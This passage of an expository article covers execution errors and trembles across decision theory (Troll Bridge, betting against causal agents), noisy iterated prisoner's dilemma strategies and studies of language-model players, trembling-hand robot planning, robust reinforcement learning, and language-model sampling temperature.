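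The agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs. It would still refuse if the loss from an explosion were only a millionth of a unit, because, given the proof, it sees no chance of crossing safely. An agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 on each trip, then find the proof and stop.

One commenter thought this reasoning was sane, at least for an agent that acts only on proofs. Demski compared it to a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she had better not try it. She judges the move by what it suggests about her before working out where it leads. Another commenter argued that an onlooker who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect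 an explosion, but that the agent itself should consider only what its crossing would cause.

Exploration rules were supposed to prevent misleading proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem. In Troll Bridge, however, the new proof depends on the agent having a bad reason to cross, and an exploration rule provides one.

Eisenstat saw Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, broadly defined as any theory that doesn't calculate the value of an act by conditioning on it. An agent using such a theory could still value crossing at 10 under the supposition in step 1. It would then cross because it preferred to, the bridge would hold, and the proof would fail at step 2.

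### Betting against a causal agent

Demski's betting argument supports the opposite conclusion. The bets on a cosmic ray were an early example, and a later version applies to any act with positive probability whose causal and conditional values differ. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem takes two boxes 99% of the time and one box 1% of the time, and a perfect predictor foresees which it will do each time. The opaque box is full 1% of the time, so taking one box has a causal value of $10,000. Its conditional value is $1,000,000, because the opaque box is full whenever the agent takes one box.

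- Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for $2. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays a thousandth of the amount by which its winnings exceed $10,000, and if they fall short, the agent owes a thousandth of the shortfall. The agent expects a 1% chance of collecting $990, so the ticket is worth $9.90 and it buys.
- While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $1. If the agent considers taking one box, it calculates that its winnings will average $10,000, so the ticket is worth nothing. If it considers taking two, the ticket is void. It sells in either case.

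The agent has lost $1 whatever it does, and it knew everything the bookmaker knew.

One commenter objected that the argument fails if the 1% comes from an exploration rule that overrides the agent's choice. An agent that scores its decision would then keep the ticket, as with the bets on a cosmic ray. Another commenter suggested changing causal decision theory to score decisions.

Demski replied that a decision theory should give good advice to all agents, including those that explore, and that causal theory advises them to sell. An agent may also be unsure what it will do only because it can't predict the result of its own calculation, and then there is no slip to account for.

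The argument does not apply to acts that an agent never takes. In XOR blackmail, a causal agent always refuses, an evidential agent always pays, and each correctly predicts the result of what it does. They disagree only about the option not taken, and a bookmaker cannot profit from a bet that is conditional on that option, because the condition is never met. Demski thinks that the homeowner should decide by choosing a policy before any letter arrives, as in the calculation that favoured never paying.

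Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a similar case against causal decision theory without an exploration rule. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer can take one or neither. The day before the sale, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average. But she predicted that he would buy at most one box, so at least one contains money. A causal buyer therefore gives one of them at least a 50% chance of being full, values it at $1.50 or more, and buys it.

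If the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents, the causal buyer accepts, because he foresees that he will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He therefore loses 20 cents for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A coin that the seller can't predict would protect the buyer. If he tosses it to choose a box, he has at least an even chance of the $3 and gains 50 cents or more on average. But the seller could watch him and empty both boxes if she sees him toss it. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so a causal buyer would pick a box without tossing the coin and be predictable again. If she instead leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, none of his options is ratifiable.

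The seller doesn't have to be very accurate. If she predicts correctly 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least a cent, but he loses about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that causal decision theory needs substantial changes. For example, the buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each box by the one that gives it the lowest expected payoff, which would lead him to buy neither.

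Demski tries to accommodate both the betting argument and Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, the agent doesn't calculate its causal expectations from its conditional ones, but it learns to make them agree for acts it might really take. In Troll Bridge, its causal and conditional expectations for crossing are both 10, so a bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The two differ only on the supposition that a proof of disaster exists, which is enough to block the proof. Demski has sketched what such a theory would need but has not constructed one.

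## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with mistaken moves

When a player in a repeated game sees what the other player did, she often has to work out whether he meant it. If he hurt her by accident, punishing him may start a feud that neither of them wants, but if he did it on purpose, ignoring it may encourage him to do it again.

Researchers usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, played over many rounds for points:

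| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting in any single round, but players who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won a computer tournament in 1980, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

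In the noisy version of the game, each intended move flips independently with probability ε. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) distinguishes these errors, which change the payoffs for that round, from misperceptions, which change only what a player believes happened.

### How one slip becomes a feud

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and player 1 defects by mistake. In the next round, player 2 copies the defection while player 1 copies player 2's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each, until one of them slips again. If the player who was due to defect slips, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was due to cooperate slips, both defect until the next slip.

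Each move is a copy of a copy of an opening move, with a chance of an error at every step. The probability that a player cooperates in round n is therefore:

P(cooperates in round n) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2ε)ⁿ

For any error rate above zero and below one half, this probability falls towards 1/2. The two players' moves in a round are also independent, because they descend from separate chains of copying. In the long run, all four outcomes are equally likely, and each player averages:

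(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points

With 1% noise, the expected payoff falls to 2.38 points by round 100. A lower error rate delays the decline but leads to the same average, because rarer errors start fewer feuds but each feud lasts longer, since it takes another error to end it. In Selten's games, by contrast, the loss from trembles goes to zero as their probability does.

### Forgiveness and contrition

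One repair is generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation but forgives some defections. The version for these payoffs forgives one defection in three (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund 1997, *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*).

A player can gain by defecting if the other player forgives defections with a probability above one third. Defecting once against a cooperator gains her 2 points. If she cooperates in the next round and the other player punishes her, she loses 3. If the other player forgives her with probability g, her expected loss is 3 × (1 − g), which is less than 2 when g is above one third.

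If c is the long-run share of moves that are cooperative when both players use this strategy, then:

c = ε + (1 − 2ε) × (1/3 + 2c/3), so c = (1 + ε) / (1 + 4ε)

At 1% noise, the players cooperate 97.1% of the time and average 2.97 points. At 10% noise, they cooperate 78.6% of the time.

Contrite tit-for-tat bases forgiveness on each player's standing rather than on chance. A player is provoked if she is in good standing and the other player isn't. She loses her good standing only if she defects without provocation, and she regains it by cooperating. The strategy is to defect only when provoked. If both players use it and player 1 defects by mistake, she cooperates in the next round while player 2 defects to punish her, and then both cooperate again. Each gets 5 points over those two rounds instead of 6.

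Another strategy, Pavlov or "win-stay, lose-shift", cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After a slip, both players defect once and then cooperate. The strategies compare as follows when both players use the same one at 1% noise:

| Strategy | Moves that are cooperative | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 |
| Pavlov | 97% | 2.95 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 97% | 2.97 |
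| Contrite tit-for-tat | 98% | 2.98 |

Contrition depends on a player knowing what she did. A contrite player judges herself by the move she actually made, so she loses good standing after an unprovoked defection even if she didn't intend it. But if she doesn't notice that her move flipped, she thinks player 2's punishment is unprovoked. She retaliates, he takes that as a new offence, and the feud resumes. Au and Nau define the noisy game so that a player can't tell when her own move went wrong, and they point out that earlier definitions leave this unclear.

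Whether generosity or contrition works better also depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) found that generosity was highly effective against players that hadn't adapted to noise, but that contrition restored cooperation faster, and without the risk of exploitation, against players that had. It also found that Pavlov wasn't robust.

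### Waiting to see whether it happens again

None of these strategies is designed to detect whether a particular defection was deliberate. Au and Nau built one that is, and they introduce it with a British officer's story from the First World War. During an informal truce, a salvo landed near the British trench, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the apology was convincing because it fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then.

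Au and Nau's program learns rules that describe the other player's recent behaviour, such as "always cooperates after mutual cooperation". When a move breaks one of these rules, the program provisionally treats it as an accident and monitors the next few rounds. If the odd behaviour persists, it infers that the other player has changed strategy. The program loses a few points by waiting when the change is real, but Au and Nau found that restoring cooperation after a feud is much harder than avoiding the feud.

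They entered nine versions in a 2005 competition with 165 programs and 10% noise, and the best came third. The top two programs each had a team of other programs written to give them points.

### Inferring what the other player meant

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, published in August 2026, replaces these rules of thumb with a calculation. The agent treats both players' intended moves as a hidden state and their performed moves as noisy evidence about it. If p is the agent's probability that the other player would mean to cooperate, then after seeing him defect:

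P(meant to cooperate | defected) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

A defection is more likely than not to be a mistake when p, the agent's prior probability that the other player intended to cooperate, is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is the probability that a player makes the opposite move to the one intended. If ε is 5%, an agent that was 95.4% sure the other player intended to cooperate should think it 52% likely that a defection was a mistake.

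The model separates two kinds of uncertainty. The agent knows the error rate, which experience can't lower, but it has to learn how the other player responds to events. It does this by counting how his inferred intentions change from round to round, and it also values moves that teach it more about him. The paper compares it with an agent that values informative moves in the same way but treats every performed move as intended. That agent mistakes the noise for something about the other player that it has yet to understand, so it never finishes learning.

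In the main experiments, each pairing played 30 games of 5,000 rounds. Playing against a copy of itself at 5% noise, the agent that inferred intentions cooperated more than the other agent did against its own copy. At about 10% noise the two did equally well, and by 15% the first agent's cooperation had collapsed. The table shows what its copies had learned by round 500:

| Noise | Chance that the other player means to cooperate after both meant to | Chance that he does so five times running | Rounds with mutual cooperation |
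|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | 79.0% | 80% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 61.4% | 60% |
| 15% | 76.1% | 25.5% | 25% |

The agents can still recognise mistakes, so a failure to do so doesn't explain the collapse. Over five rounds, the agent can attribute up to two defections to noise at all three noise levels. Even at 15% noise, a player who always meant to cooperate would have a 97% chance of defecting no more than twice.

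The slips are independent of everything else, but reactions to them can make both players' intentions hostile. After an unlucky run of slips, one agent concludes that the other is hostile and starts defecting on purpose. The other correctly infers this and retaliates on purpose too.

The paper predicts that cooperation collapses once the chance of five cooperative intentions in a row drops below one half. The last two columns match closely, but this supports the prediction less strongly than it appears to, because both columns come from the same games and cover only three noise levels.

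Agents cooperated more when they updated their models of each other less often. In shorter tuning runs at 10% noise, copies that planned five rounds ahead both cooperated 74% of the time when they updated every 50 rounds, but only 17% of the time when they updated every five. Agents also cooperated more when they began by expecting reciprocity. At 15% noise, these agents kept mutual cooperation at 71%, compared with 26% for agents that began with no expectations.

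Tit-for-tat doesn't form beliefs that it could revise, so this collapse doesn't happen in play against it. The paper reports that inferring intentions gives a consistent advantage against tit-for-tat, but the advantage may be small. In the tuning runs, the two agents' scores against tit-for-tat were within 0.05 points of each other at every noise level. Without their curiosity, neither agent achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds.

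Against Pavlov, both agents learned to defect almost all the time. Pavlov responds to constant defection by alternating between cooperation and defection, so the defector alternately scores 5 and 1. This averages 3, and cooperating would score no more.

The agent that infers intentions also has an advantage in this comparison, because only that agent knows the true error rate. An agent facing a real opponent would have to estimate that rate.

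### Language models that depart from simple rules

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, make such an estimate for five commercial language models. Each model played 2,000 ten-round games against itself, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 instead of points. Han and colleagues added no noise. They multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

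They then compared each player's moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and Pavlov. The table gives the share of rounds in which a player departed from whichever rule fitted its game best:

| Model | All games | Smallest penalties | Largest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 21.2% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.7% | 17.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.8% | 4.8% | 13.6% |
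| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 7.4% | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.3% | 9.2% | 3.7% |

Han and colleagues treat the overall figures as equivalent to an error rate, but warn against reading too much into them. Because the comparison picks the best of four rules after the game is over, two players who tossed fair coins in every round would depart from the nearest rule only about 33% of the time. A rate of 21% is therefore closer to the rate for coin-tossing than to the 0% expected from players who always follow a rule.

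Some of the departures don't look like slips. Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change the best move, so if players slipped at a fixed rate, departures should be equally common however large the penalties are. If players took more care to avoid mistakes that carry larger penalties, as Myerson supposed, departures should become rarer as the penalties grow, but this happened only with Grok.

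The only known source of real execution errors in the study was the program that read the models' replies. If it couldn't interpret a reply after three attempts, it recorded a defection. Han and colleagues checked the rate of these default defections in each run against a limit of 2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had none in 40,000 decisions.

A player can also perfectly follow a rule that isn't among the four. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with a partner that defects once and then always cooperates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 as an unforgiving player that defects permanently after a single bad experience, a rule known as grim trigger.

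Against that partner, a grim-trigger player makes the same moves as Pavlov, so the comparison would yield the wrong rule and no errors. If the partner instead plays tit-for-tat and defects by mistake in round 3 of ten, the closest rule is tit-for-tat, with one departure. The grim-trigger player makes no mistakes in either game, but would appear to have an error rate of 0% in the first and 10% in the second.

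A longer list of rules would account for more of the departures. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 13 fixed strategies as opponents, including grim trigger and one that punishes repeated defections more and more heavily. Models may also base their moves on much more than the last round. In a transcript from *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout could see the previous 80 rounds of a different game. It reviewed the record of cooperation and mentioned tit-for-tat as a reason to keep cooperating.

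Han and colleagues found that all five models' moves depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. The models could have a habit of repeating themselves, which would be another rule missing from the list. But the pattern could also come from pooling players given different instructions, since a group in which some always cooperate and others always defect would show it too. The instructions had large effects. Qwen cooperated 80% of the time when told it was selfish and 7% when told it was cooperative. Han and colleagues suspect that some models took "cooperative" to mean helping the police, because the prompt describes a police interrogation.

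If so, Qwen did what it decided to do but misunderstood what the experimenters wanted. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates mistaken goals, plans and actions in this way. In one of its puzzles, an agent wastes a key and can no longer reach the red gem it wants. People watching and a model that allowed for poor planning both still inferred that the agent wanted the red gem. A model that allowed only for random slips shifted its estimate of the goal towards the yellow gem, which the agent could still reach.

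An opponent can lose points by mistaking a deliberate strategy for slips. If she assumes that a 20% departure rate consists of accidents and forgives them all, a player who deliberately defects in one round out of five averages 3.4 points to her 2.4, leaving aside her own slips. Showing a model the same history many times would help distinguish slips from strategy. Random sampling makes the model's replies vary, but a departure that recurs nearly every time is part of its policy. An occasional departure could be either a slip or a deliberate mixed strategy.

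## Planning for a robot that may issue the wrong action

Han and colleagues had to guess which of a language model's moves were slips, but a robot's builders can often measure how frequently the robot does something other than what it chose. They can then put that rate into the model the robot plans with.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) apply Selten's tremble to robot planning in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*. Their robot sometimes issues an instruction it didn't intend, which the rest of the machine carries out perfectly. They contrast this with earlier work on noisy motors, in which the robot issues the right instruction but moves inaccurately, like the robot that tried to move 3 units and moved 3.042.

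Suppose a robot means to pick up a red block and picks up a blue one. Its command log will show "blue" if it issued the wrong instruction and "red" if the motor went wrong. Yu and colleagues' own example makes this distinction less clear, because they suggest that "drifting" could make their robot put a block in the wrong place, which sounds more like a motor fault.

### Putting slips into the model

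Yu and colleagues write the robot's goals in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a language for describing the order of events in a run that ends. It has operators for "next" and "until", which can also be used to express "eventually" and "always". A goal might be "eventually every block is in its place" or "the top block stays in storage until both pillars are standing".

The problem is to find the strategy most likely to achieve the goal when the robot may issue an action other than the one it intended. When the robot intends action a in state s, err(s, a) gives the probability that it issues each of the available actions. This error channel can vary with the state. In one of the paper's examples, the robot issues the intended action 90% of the time, a second action 4% of the time, and a third 6% of the time. If the robot decides to do nothing, it always does nothing.

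To solve it, Yu and colleagues build a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each state. They keep the original states and actions, and put the slips into the probabilities:

P(next state s′ | state s, intended action a) = Σ err(s, a)(a′), summed over every action a′ that leads from s to s′

The best strategy in this model is provably also the best strategy for the original problem. Whether a goal containing "until" is met depends on what has already happened, so the planner translates the goal into an automaton that tracks progress toward it. The planner then pairs each state of the world with each state of the automaton. Standard algorithms can find the strategy most likely to reach a pair in which the goal has been met.

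A robot that plans this way evaluates its decisions, since the consequences it assigns to each intended action already include those of issuing the wrong one by mistake. The plan doesn't depend on whether the error occurs when the robot issues the action or when its motor carries it out, because the same errors at the same rates produce the same model.

### Slips and interference together

In a harder version of the problem, a person shares the robot's workspace and can move blocks after each of its actions. Yu and colleagues have no probabilities for what the person will do, so they assume the worst. If V(s) is the probability of eventually achieving the goal from state s, then:

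V(s) = maxₐ Σ err(s, a)(a′) × [lowest V(s′) that the person can bring about after a′], summed over a′

The robot therefore averages over its own errors but assumes the person will respond in the worst way possible. Suppose it issues the intended action 90% of the time, after which the person can leave it with a 90% or a 60% chance of success. The other 10% of the time it issues a different action, after which the person can leave it with a 50% or a 20% chance. The worst-case chance of success from choosing the intended action is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

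The time needed to compute a strategy to within a precision δ grows in proportion to:

(number of states)² × (number of actions) × (most outcome sets for one action) × log(1/δ)

An outcome set contains the states the person can choose among after one issued action. The number of states is the main obstacle. Even without slips, planning for LTLf goals against an adversary can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the domain and doubly exponentially with the length of the goal.

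Yu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot building an arch from two to six blocks. With five blocks, their encoding allows about a billion states, but most are physically impossible, such as one block being in two places. They removed these and limited the number of times the person could interfere, since someone who could interfere forever could always prevent the robot from finishing. A laptop then took the following times to compute a strategy:

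| Moves allowed to the person | States | Time to compute a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,724 | 46 seconds |
| 5 | 2,586 | 132 seconds |
| 8 | 3,879 | 347 seconds |

In an example run, the robot puts a blue block in the wrong place by mistake, and the person puts a red block where the blue one should have gone. The robot removes the red block and eventually finishes the arch. The experiments show that the method is fast enough for small problems, but they don't compare its success rate with that of a planner that ignores slips.

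### A path beside a cliff

Ignoring slips can be expensive even in a very simple problem. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in ten steps along the edge of a cliff, or in 14 steps by a route well away from it. Each step costs 1. A slip over the edge costs 100, after which someone puts the robot back on the path to continue. If each step beside the cliff has a probability p of such a slip, the expected costs are:

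cliff path = 10 + 10 × p × 100 = 10 + 1,000p

detour = 14

The detour is therefore better when p is above 0.4%. At 0.1% the cliff path is as bad as 11 steps, and at 1% it is as bad as 20. If a fall ended the trip instead, the threshold would be about 0.43%. A robot that evaluated acts would compare 10 steps with 14 and take the cliff path however often it slipped.

Yu and colleagues' planner would make the opposite choice if its goal were to reach the charger without ever falling. It maximises the probability of success without penalising extra steps, so it would take the detour even if the robot slipped only once in a billion steps.

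### Q-learning and Sarsa

A robot that doesn't know the costs in advance has to learn them by trying things. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in the section *Q-learning*, uses a cliff to compare two ways of doing this. Both algorithms keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state, and after each move they shift that estimate towards a target:

Q-learning's target = reward + value of the best action in the next state

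Sarsa's target = reward + value of the action the agent actually takes in the next state

These targets differ when the agent explores. In the textbook's example, it takes a random action 10% of the time. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row of a grid, with a cliff between them. The shortest route, along the cliff's edge, takes 13 moves, and a route along the top row takes 17, so the detour again adds four steps. A quarter of random moves go down, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step along the edge, about six times the threshold in the charger example.

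Q-learning finds the shortest route, which would be best if the agent never moved at random. But the agent still makes random moves to explore, so it sometimes falls. Sarsa learns the longer, safer route and gets more reward during training. Sarsa's estimates include the effects of its own later random moves, much as Selten's players take their own later mistakes into account. Q-learning's estimates leave those effects out, much as players in a quasi-perfect equilibrium ignore their own later mistakes. If exploration gradually stops, both algorithms end up with the shortest route.

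*On-Policy Learning*, from another textbook, shows Sarsa changing its mind as the exploration rate changes. In its example, going up is the best first move for an agent that doesn't explore, but it leads to a place where random moves are dangerous:

| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, at any exploration rate | 19.48 | 23.28 |
| Sarsa, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 |
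| Sarsa, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 |

The textbook recommends Sarsa for an agent that will keep exploring after deployment, and Q-learning for one that will stop exploring once it has learned.

A trembling hand can still cause errors after training ends. Q-learning allows for these errors if the robot records the action it commanded, because it then evaluates decisions rather than the acts that result. Suppose the robot commands a step to the right, slips down and falls. If it records "right", the fall lowers its estimate for commanding a step to the right on the edge, and it learns to take the detour when slips are common enough. If its wheel sensors lead it to record "down", it learns that stepping down is dangerous and stepping right is safe, so it keeps to the edge.

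### Commanded and executed actions

Yu and colleagues' robot can see where every block ends up, but the robot in Yoon and Kim's model has noisy sensors as well as noisy motors, so it may not know what it has just done. The model's channel from commanded to executed actions therefore affects the robot's beliefs as well as its expected rewards. After each command, the robot considers every action it may have executed and gives more weight to those that make its sensor readings more likely.

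Suppose the robot commands a left turn, knowing that it turns the wrong way 10% of the time, and then bumps into something. If bumps follow 80% of right turns and only 5% of left turns, the probability that it turned right is:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

Yoon and Kim get their measure of distinguishability, 1 − 2α for an error rate of α, by comparing the probabilities of the actions that follow each command:

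| | Robot turns left | Robot turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Commands left | 1 − α | α |
| Commands right | α | 1 − α |

The entries in each column differ by 1 − 2α. Half the sum of the two differences is also 1 − 2α, which is 0.8 when α is 10% and 0.2 when α is 40%. When α is 50%, the robot is equally likely to turn either way under both commands, so someone watching it turn would learn nothing about which command it had issued.

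Yoon and Kim prove that adding more noise to the executed action never makes two commands easier to distinguish, but they caution that it doesn't always shrink the difference in value between them. With the worker's three buttons, for example, a 5% slip rate turned a $2 advantage for the $10 button into a $48.50 disadvantage. In problems where noise does shrink the differences in value, the robot can use a coarser estimate of where it is, because a finer one wouldn't change what it should do.

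### Preparing for the worst slip

So far, the robot's slips have had known probabilities. Another approach assumes that an adversary chooses them. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, propose two models of this kind. In one, an adversary takes control with a fixed probability and performs the most damaging action available. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, write the value of a state in this model as:

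V(s) = (1 − ρ) × maxₐ Q(s, a) + ρ × min_b Q(s, b)

Here ρ is the probability that the adversary takes over, and Q(s, a) is the value of performing a in state s and continuing under the same conditions.

Suppose 1% of the robot's commands go wrong on the cliff path. If each error moves the robot in one of four directions at random, its chance of falling is 0.25% a step, and the path's expected cost is 12.5. If every error sends it over the edge, the expected cost is 20. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore takes the detour, which costs 1.5 more than the cliff path if errors are random. That robot switches to the detour at an error rate of 0.4%, whereas a robot that plans for random errors switches at 1.6%.

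Liu and colleagues trained an agent on a cliff like Sutton and Barto's, with an adversary choosing its action 20% of the time. They tested it with random errors and with errors that always moved it down. Overall, it earned much more than an agent trained without errors. They didn't compare it with an agent trained with random errors, so the result doesn't show that preparing for the worst is better than preparing for the average. They also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, learning against this adversary takes no more experience than learning to solve the hardest ordinary problems of the same size.

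In Tessler and colleagues' other model, the adversary nudges every action a little instead of occasionally replacing one. They compare replacing an action to a sudden push, and constant nudging to a robot being heavier than expected. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also studies nudges, with a limit on the size of each.

Nudges can make it worthwhile for the robot to randomise. Suppose a robot earns 1 for moving a full unit left or right and proportionally less for a shorter move. The performed move is a weighted average of the robot's choice (90%) and the adversary's (10%). If the robot always goes right, the adversary pushes left, and the robot earns 0.8. If the robot picks its direction with a coin toss that the adversary can't predict, a push to the left shortens its rightward moves to 0.8 but leaves its leftward moves at 1,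 so it averages 0.9. When the adversary instead replaces whole actions, its best choice doesn't depend on what the robot intended, and Tessler and colleagues prove that the robot never needs to randomise.

Simulated robots trained against both kinds of adversary did better than ordinary ones in most tasks, even when nothing interfered with their actions. One exception was balancing a pole, where robots trained against takeovers did worse than ordinary ones, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for them to learn the task.

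An error can also persist. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) multiplies a robot's actions by factors that stay fixed throughout each episode, to represent problems such as a worn motor. One bad movement is then evidence that the next will go wrong in the same way, whereas in models with independent slips it is not. The method doesn't cover delayed actions or motors that have reached their limit.

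Caution also has a drawback when the errors are in what the agent sees. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested agents whose observations an attacker could alter. Choosing actions by their worst-case value provided most of the protection, but could make the agents too cautious when there was no attacker.

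### Robots that estimate their own errors

These planners need someone to supply an error rate or a limit on the disturbances. A robot that has to measure its own error rate may need a lot of practice. To be 95% confident that it slips on fewer than 0.4% of steps, it would have to take about 750 practice steps in a row, away from the cliff, without slipping.

The robot also has to detect its errors, and for this it does matter where the error occurs. It can detect a faulty motor by comparing its commands with its movements. If it issued the wrong command, its movements will still match the command, so it needs a separate record of what it intended.

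Outside observers usually have no record of what an agent intended to do. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) presents a program that estimates a darts player's accuracy from where the darts land, without data on where the player aimed. The program keeps 1,000 guesses about the player's accuracy and choice of targets, and gives more weight to those that better explain each throw. It did much better than an earlier method when simulated players' errors were larger in one direction than another. But when a player's accuracy changed gradually, the program's estimates were still getting worse at the end of the test.

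The two methods also gave different results for real baseball pitchers. The earlier method implied that 54% of Jacob deGrom's fastballs aimed at the middle of the strike zone would land inside it, while the new one implied 98%, and the true figure is unknown.

Some recent robot planners estimate how likely a whole plan is to work instead of how often a single command goes wrong. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a planner that simulates each plan 16 times, or 24 times for its physical robot, varying the conditions and the way the robot carries out the plan. With 16 simulations, the estimated chance of success has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, which is too imprecise for the cliff path. At the 0.4% threshold, the robot would fall on about 4% of trips, and 16 simulations would include no falls about half the time. The estimate is also too optimistic if the planner has revised the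 plan using the same simulations.

The planner in *D-World* (2026) uses a language model to search for movements, and reports a confidence that each will work on the real robot. It bases this confidence partly on how far earlier movements differed from its simulation. The system records the confidence but doesn't require a minimum before the robot acts.

Such estimates can be reliable in some conditions and poor in others. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) tests a planner that predicts errors in its own estimate of its state. These are sensing errors rather than slips. The planner could partly predict them, and allowing for them modestly improved its success rate. But the accuracy of its predictions varied greatly with the operating conditions and with how far ahead it was looking.

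## Random sampling and computing faults in language models

A robot's builders have to measure how often it slips, but the people who run a language model can choose how random its output will be. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

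P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. Suppose a model controls the worker's button panel, and its next token can be "left", "right" or "stop", with scores of 6, 3 and 0:

| Temperature | "left" | "right" | "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |

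The program that runs the model then draws a token at random with these probabilities. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so by convention the program takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

Operators can also exclude the least likely tokens. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's Claude models consider only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability that is typically 0.99 or 0.999. With a limit of 0.99 and a temperature of 1, the model at the button panel would never output "stop".

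### What the model decides

If the model's decision is the most likely token, sampling can make the model do something other than what it decided. At a temperature of 1, the model at the panel slips in this way 5% of the time. These slips are a little like Myerson's, because tokens with lower scores are sampled less often. But a token's score doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be, so a serious mistake can be as likely as a minor one.

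Choosing the most likely token at each step can also produce the less likely answer. Suppose a model's reply begins with "Left" 40% of the time, "The" 35% and "I" 25%, and that replies beginning with "Left" recommend the left button while all others recommend the right one. Greedy decoding always recommends the left button, although 60% of sampled replies recommend the right one.

Alternatively, the model's decision may be whichever token the program draws. The model then continues its reply from that token, whether or not it was the most likely one. On this view, sampling is part of how the model decides, and slips can only happen afterwards, for example when another program misreads the reply.

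The distribution itself is probably the best candidate for the decision. The operator chose the temperature and the cut-off on purpose, so the distribution is a mixed strategy and the drawn token is the performed act. An error is anything that makes the program draw from a different distribution, so drawing "right" from this one is not an error. A single odd token can't prove that an error occurred, but a long run of them can be strong evidence.

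An observer who knows the distribution normally learns nothing about anything else from the draw itself, which is what Demski's theorem about evidential and causal agents required. But computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a predictor with the model and the seed could, in principle, foresee every draw.

### Rare draws in long outputs

A token that is very unlikely at any one step can become likely over a long output. If the chance of an odd token is p at every step, the chance of at least one in n tokens is:

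P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a chance of one in 10,000 per token, this gives:

| Tokens written | Chance of at least one odd token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance to 1% over 10,000 tokens, the operator would need a rate of about one in a million per token. Lowering the temperature can reduce the rate this much. If the model at the button panel is given the same choice 1,000 times, it has a 91% chance of outputting "stop" at least once at a temperature of 1, but only a 0.6% chance at 0.5.

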